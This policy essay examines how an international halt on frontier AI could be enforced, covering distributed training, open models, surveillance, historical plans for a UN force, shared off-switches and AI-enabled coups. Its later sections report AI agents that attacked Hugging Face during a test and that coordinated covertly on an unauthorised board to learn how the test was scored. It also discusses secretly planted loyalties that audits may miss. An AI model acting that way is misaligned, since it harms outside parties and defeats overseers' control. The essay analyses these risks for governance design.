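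A public project has to advertise for volunteers, so regulators can find its organisers and order them to stop. Organisers who keep a project secret need accomplices they can trust. They would need about 25 clusters of 16 H100s to perform 10^24 operations in a month. Performing 10^27 in a year would take 2,000 such clusters, with about $1 billion worth of chips, and any of the owners could inform the police. Almost no criminal group could run a project that large today, but if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, 74 clusters could do equivalent work after three years.

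Scher and Thiergart think that distributed training may force a regime to monitor even fairly small data centres. A simpler legal step would be to treat clusters working on the same model as a single cluster, wherever they are, so that joining an unapproved run becomes an offence in itself. Police would then need help from every country involved. In March 2026, Southeast Asian governments met in Manila to discuss using their treaty on mutual legal assistance to investigate and prosecute export control offences across borders. An AI regime could use the same kind of treaty. However, requests for evidence under such treaties often take months, and Templar could break the ban in two weeks.

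### Models that anyone can copy

Someone who already has a capable model can skip most of the training. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, both above the MIRI draft's ban threshold. An agreement could stop developers from making more such models, but it could not recall the existing copies.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. By a standard rule of thumb, training uses six operations per parameter for each word fragment. Further training of a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million fragments takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or five to six hours on one H100 at full speed. That could change the model's behaviour, including how often it refuses requests, but would probably not make it much more capable. Such a small adaptation would be legal because it is far below the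 draft's reporting threshold.

Developers can also easily split larger adaptations across many sites. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines, linked over the internet, to improve an openly released 32-billion-parameter model. Much of the work in this kind of training is having the model attempt problems, which separate machines can do with little communication. In Prime Intellect's run, the machines generating these attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

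A model is best controlled before anyone outside its developer has a copy. The developer can keep it in a few well-guarded data centres and let customers use it only over the internet. Inspectors can then monitor those sites, and the developer can block users or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach because many possible rules depend on monitoring every running copy, which is very hard once copies can leave the data centre. Developers would have to pay for the security, with help from national intelligence agencies against foreign spies. Governments would have to decide whether to ban the open release of models above some capability level. A ban would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

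Chip-based enforcement loses most of its effectiveness once a capable model is available to anyone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but gpt-oss-120B can run on one H100. Police could no longer concentrate on a few hundred large data centres, because any of millions of machines might be running the model, and most of their owners would be using it lawfully. Police would have to look for harmful acts, such as cyberattacks or attempts to make a weapon, and restrict access to whatever else those acts require. For biological weapons, that includes pathogens and the machines that make DNA, but a cyberattack may require little beyond the model and an internet connection.

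### Bostrom's argument for near-universal surveillance

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) sets out the hypothesis that people will eventually invent a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. The clearest example of such a technology is an easy method of mass destruction that uses common materials. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and asks what governments would need to be able to do if it were.

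Deterrence would not be enough in that case. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a method whatever the punishment. He suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, depending on whether a new method would let one person kill everyone or a million people.

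Restricting materials works well for some technologies, but not when the materials are already widely available. Chip controls, for example, work only if dangerous AI needs scarce hardware. Bostrom would also discourage research that makes a dangerous technology easier to produce, such as research on using lasers to enrich uranium in smaller plants. The MIRI draft limits research into efficient training for the same reason.

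For the remaining cases, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. At that rate, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or slightly more than 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates. This is roughly a thousand times the €1 billion estimated earlier for the mixed system of inspecting 1,000 data centres.

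Automation makes the staffing plausible, but innocent people would bear much of the burden. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01% of eight billion people each day, officers would have to review 800,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 29,000 full-time staff. Even people the software never flagged would be recorded constantly.

The most serious objection is that a government could use the system to crush opposition permanently. Bostrom describes safeguards such as blurred images and close supervision of the officers, but these depend on the government that runs the system. He acknowledges serious potential downsides but leaves them almost entirely aside. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general ability to prevent such disasters would require.

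Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, and illustrates this with a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after persecution in the Cultural Revolution. A fictional case is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and a few new extremists could matter a lot if one person could cause a catastrophe. Ćirković would rather work against totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can restrict the dangerous ones at the source. Both measures are meant to add to Bostrom's proposals, not replace them.

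Surveilling individuals would also do nothing to make governments agree on AI limits or keep to them. Bostrom says solving that problem would require effective global governance as well.

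## A central authority with its own forces

Effective global governance, in Bostrom's sense, has to work even when a powerful state thinks its vital interests are at stake. A multilateral regime cannot guarantee this against the United States or China, because it would depend on them for most of its force. A central authority would have its own forces. Between 1945 and 1962, several planners estimated what such an authority would need to control nuclear weapons or prevent war. Their estimates are a useful starting point, since proposals for a central AI authority have said little about the size of its forces.

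### Plans from the early nuclear age

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. But the plan gave the authority no army. Without the veto, the Security Council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but other countries would have had to fight it.

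The two governments also disagreed about who should disarm first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 10 March 1947* (1947) sent the commission's first report back for more work. In 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

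The UN was meanwhile trying to raise an army. Article 43 of its Charter obliges members to make troops available to the Security Council under special agreements. In June 1947 the Council asked the military chiefs of its five permanent members how large the total force should be. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) reports that the United States had in mind about 300,000 men and the Soviet Union 125,000. The Soviet delegation argued that a large force was unnecessary because the only likely aggressor, Germany, was already under Allied control.

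The American figure was an estimate for the whole force, but later accounts sometimes misread it. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) quotes a former UN official who took it for the number of troops the United States itself would send. In *Memorandum by the United States Army Representative* (1947), Ridgway, the American general on the committee, recommended that the US Army contribute two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 people.

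The talks failed more over control of the force than over its size. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute equally, while the other four wanted "comparable" contributions that could differ widely between land, sea and air. The United Nations' *Article 43* prints both texts. The Soviet delegation also wanted troops to leave within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task, and it opposed a general duty to provide bases. Geib explains that the Soviet Union feared the United States, which could count on a majority in the UN, would use the force for its own ends. In July 1948 the committee's Soviet chairman told the Council that the work could go no further until its members agreed on principles (Vasiliev 1948, *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*). No state has signed an Article 43 agreement.

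In November 1945, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, had proposed a much smaller force with far more powerful weapons. His plan, described in *Atoms for Police* (Musto 2020), was for a UN air force with 25 American atomic bombs, divided among five bases around the world. All countries would then stop making such bombs. No more than a fifth of the personnel could share a nationality, and a tax on international travel would pay for the force. A retired American general put its strength at about 5,000 men and asked, "Who is to guard these guardians?" The Truman administration rejected the plan, partly because it wanted to keep the American atomic monopoly.

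The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn worked out the most detailed scheme in *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958. States would disarm over about a decade, keeping only lightly armed police. As they disarmed, a UN Peace Force of volunteers would grow, with no country supplying more than 3% of its members. A separate UN agency would hold nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly could release only in extreme circumstances. The scheme needed a new UN Charter, and no major power adopted it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues have since revived the idea, again alongside comprehensive arms control.

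In 1962 the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield completed *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations*, a study for the US State Department. He considered national disarmament essential to such a world and thought governments might accept it quickly only after a grave crisis or a war.

| Plan | Central force | What states would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stassen, 1945 | About 5,000 people, 25 atomic bombs | Everything except atomic bombs |
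| American estimate, 1947 | 300,000 people, 1,250 bombers, 2,250 fighters | All their other forces |
| French estimate, 1947 | 16 divisions, 775 bombers, 300 fighters | All their other forces |
| British estimate, 1947 | 8 to 12 divisions, 600 bombers, 400 fighters | All their other forces |
| Soviet estimate, 1947 | 125,000 people, 600 bombers, 300 fighters | All their other forces |
| Clark and Sohn, 1960 edition | 200,000 to 600,000 people, plus a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million | Police, at most 500,000 in any country |
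| Bloomfield, 1962 | About 500,000 people, 50 to 100 nuclear missiles | Police |

### The force needed depends on what states keep

The force estimated in 1947 was not designed to overrule a permanent member of the Security Council, even though the estimates look large. Each of the five could veto its use, and each would have kept a bigger army at home. Clark, Sohn and Bloomfield wanted a force that could overrule any country, and a similar number of troops would have been enough only because the great powers would have disarmed.

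China now has about two million active troops and the United States about 1.3 million. Either military would outnumber the Clark and Sohn force at its full strength of 600,000, and both countries also have nuclear weapons. If both had only police, the same force could probably defeat either of them. When UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed reviving Article 43 in 1992, he admitted that forces raised under it might never be able to deal with a major modern army.

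A central authority needs more force if states may have hidden weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports that Sohn wanted UN police to have enough atomic weapons to offset any that the great powers concealed from inspectors. An AI authority that relied on its own AI systems to outmatch a violator's would likewise need spare computing power to offset any that the violator had hidden.

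Suppose the authority wanted ten times as much computing power as the largest hidden cluster. If that cluster could have a million chips, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound, the authority would need ten million, or half of today's world total. If inspectors could rule out hidden clusters of more than 10,000 chips, the authority would need only 100,000. Better verification therefore reduces the force needed as well as the number of false accusations.

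Chips in declared data centres are a different problem, because a host government can send in its army. If the world's chips were in 200 sites and the authority kept 100 guards on duty at each, it would need about 100,000 guards to cover all shifts. The guards at a site could stop a criminal gang but not the Chinese or American army. It would be cheaper to keep a few people at each site who could disable the chips before soldiers reached them.

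The State Department report on which Baruch's plan was based also proposed spreading atomic plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants of their own. Spreading data centres in the same way might prevent one country from dominating the rest, but it would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to end.

A small international force can succeed when the major powers consent. In late 1934 the League of Nations sent 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to the Saar, a territory between France and Germany, to keep order during a vote on its future. The soldiers never had to use their weapons. France and Germany had accepted their presence, so the force did not have to be strong enough to fight either country.

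### Pooled forces, a standing force or shared switches

MIRI compares its proposed agreement to a defensive military coalition. It argues that former rivals have joined forces before when they faced an urgent common threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany in 1941. Members would pledge their own forces and act together against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The coalition would need no new army, and each government would stay in command of its troops.

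It also lets each government decide whether to send troops. When the Security Council enlarged its mission in Rwanda in 1994, none of the 19 governments that had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN agreed to contribute. Lopez-Claros and colleagues add that peacekeepers report to commanders at home as well as to the UN, and that those commanders want to avoid casualties. Ridgway warned in 1947 that if a Russian commander wasted American lives, public opinion might force the United States to withdraw its contingent, and the whole operation could collapse. A coalition against a dangerous AI project would have a stronger motive to act than the governments that stayed out of Rwanda, because its members would think their own survival was at stake. But if the violator were the United States or China, the coalition would lose much of its strength.

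A standing force could deploy without waiting for contributions. Its members would train together and owe their careers to the authority. Albert Einstein recommended such a force in 1932, arguing that it should mix nationalities down to the level of individual soldiers and officers. The force would still need bases, and the host countries could cut off its supplies. Its greatest difficulty, which Clark, Sohn and Bloomfield identified, is that unless the great powers disarm, it could coerce only weaker states, and the great powers can already coerce those without it.

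The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, combines a central body with national checks on it. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few remote sites, supervise advanced development there and monitor how members used the resulting AI. The argument for this much centralisation is that a ban on certain systems would still leave states competing to automate their industries and armies as fast as possible. Members would hold remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could activate together. In an extreme case, a state with suitable weapons could also bomb the sites.

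The number of states needed to use the switches matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 1% chance every year of wanting to shut the project down for a bad reason and a 50% chance of being willing to act when the project is dangerous. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Members needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year | Chance of a shutdown when one is needed |
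| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | Below 0.001% | 38% |

A threshold of three out of ten looks like a good compromise if members decide independently, but allies often decide together. If three members always followed the same leader, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would return to about 1% a year. Someone could also steal enough members' codes to use the switches, and the switches would not shut down chips hidden elsewhere.

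A more basic tension is that shared control relies on armed states to restrain the central body, whereas Clark, Sohn and Bloomfield wanted to disarm states so that none could resist it. A government that could destroy the central sites could also threaten to do so whenever it disliked a decision. Shared control therefore gives up some power over the strongest states in return for protection against a captured authority. That trade seems reasonable if the main danger is abuse of the central project, but less so if it is a great power secretly building its own.

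### What would replace the soldiers

Stassen's force of 5,000 men with atomic bombs was meant to do a job for which American officers wanted 300,000 men without atomic bombs. AI could further reduce the number of people needed for surveillance, analysis and combat. Monitoring 1,000 data centres remotely would take about 600 inspectors by the earlier estimate, compared with 10,000 if inspectors were always on site.

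The number of staff needed for analysis could shrink further. The group of 128 chips in the earlier bandwidth example produces 100,000 word fragments a second, while a person reads about five. Because the chips can run day and night, they could get through roughly as much text as 100,000 full-time staff. This compares only volume, and the chips might miss things a good analyst would notice.

If one person could supervise 100 drones in combat, the authority could run 10,000 drones with about 500 supervisors, counting all shifts. It would still need people to repair, transport and guard the drones until robots could do those jobs.

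States can automate their armies too. If China and the United States replaced soldiers with drones as quickly as the authority did, all three would employ fewer people, but the balance of power between them would stay about the same. Automation would let a small central force overrule a large state only if the agreement stopped states from automating as much as the authority did, a restriction that would be another form of disarmament.

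The authority would depend on suppliers of chips, electricity, satellites and drone parts instead of on soldiers. If it ran a million chips that lasted five years each, it would have to replace 200,000 a year. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States could each interrupt that supply, though stockpiles would help for a while. A host country could also threaten to cut off the power.

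Trusted software is the hardest of these to obtain. As with an AI inspector, members would suspect bias in a model from another country's company, and violators could practise against any model they could download. If the authority trained its own model, it would become a frontier developer and, under the MIRI draft, violate the ban it was supposed to enforce.

Such an authority might last a very long time once it had suitable AI systems. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They assume the AI can do anything people can and reliably follows its goals. Human institutions change because leaders die and their successors disagree. An AI system is data, so an institution could keep many copies, correct errors in them and consult an unaltered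 early version whenever later ones seemed to have drifted from the original goals. The institution would also need enough power to keep out rivals, which it could have if most of the world's economic and military powers helped to set it up.

This stability would be useful for a halt that has to last decades, but it would also preserve any mistake in the founding instructions. A treaty that governments dislike usually weakens as officials stop applying it, whereas automated enforcers might keep applying it exactly.

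### Enforcers who can refuse

Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But refusal does not always stop an operation. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent his troops in under another commander.

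Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose machines can do the work of soldiers and officials no longer needs their cooperation. They describe AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, and systems with secret loyalties planted by a developer or intruder. They also warn about a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. A unified authority could create all three dangers at once, and if states had disarmed, no outside army would be left to reverse a coup.

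If an unlawful operation needs 100 people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all make the same choice. If they do, the same 10% chance of refusal leaves a 90% chance that the operation goes ahead. Real soldiers influence each other, so 0.003% is far too low, but the difference would remain large.

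Developers could train AI enforcers to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind. A well-trained model might refuse more consistently than frightened soldiers. But somebody has to define which orders are unlawful, and whoever controls the model's training could later remove the refusal from every copy.

Automated enforcers may also act without orders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

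METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

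OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a carefully restricted system would attack someone. It is better evidence of how supervision can fail, because the agents coordinated despite being kept apart, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to them. An authority with armed drones would have to notice such a failure within minutes. The officers in Moscow prevented an attack by staying out of it, but this one went ahead even though about 500 agents stayed out.

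### Safeguards and how they could fail

The authority could require several independent approvals before it acts. As with split keys for chip licences, no one person or government could then give an order alone. Stassen's proposal and Clark and Sohn's both capped each nationality's share of the force for the same reason. Copies of an AI model have no nationality, so the equivalent would be to require models from different developers to agree. If each of two models wrongly approved 1% of attacks, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve the same attack only 0.01% of the time. If half of each model's errors were shared, the rate would be about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. Shared errors are likely because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

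Members could also audit the authority's software, including its training data and its record of orders. Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to look for secret loyalties. An audit can find a hidden instruction but can't rule one out, since it might take effect only in a situation that nobody tested. Members would also need evidence that the authority was running the version they had audited. If the authority published everything, violators could search the software for weaknesses. Letting each member's experts examine it in a sealed room would reduce that risk, though smaller members might not have suitable experts.

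A narrow mandate limits the damage if other safeguards fail. According to Musto, James Conant, who helped oversee the American atomic bomb project, wrote in 1945 that an international force should have only enough bombs to destroy a few cities, in case some leader or ideology captured it. An AI authority might similarly have the means to disable data centres but no ground troops and no power to police individuals.

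However, mandates tend to grow. The UN had ten peacekeeping operations with about 9,600 military personnel in early 1988, and 34 with 73,400 at the end of 1994. Over the following decades the Security Council also took up terrorism, human rights and the building of court systems. An AI authority would also have a technical reason to expand, because better algorithms would keep reducing the size of the clusters it had to control. The treaty could require members to vote on each reduction, but they might then respond too slowly to a sudden advance.

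Requiring human approval for any use of force would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But people do not always correct a machine in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system wrongly identified a British jet and an American one as missiles. The crews had very little time to check, and Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

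An AI authority would usually have much longer. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 H100s, it would have up to 117 days, so several people could review the evidence before an attack without much added risk. Automatic fire might be necessary only against drones or missiles approaching the authority's own sites. The reviewers would need the right to see the evidence themselves and protection from dismissal. Otherwise the authority's leaders could replace anyone who refused to approve an attack, as the Chinese army replaced Xu.
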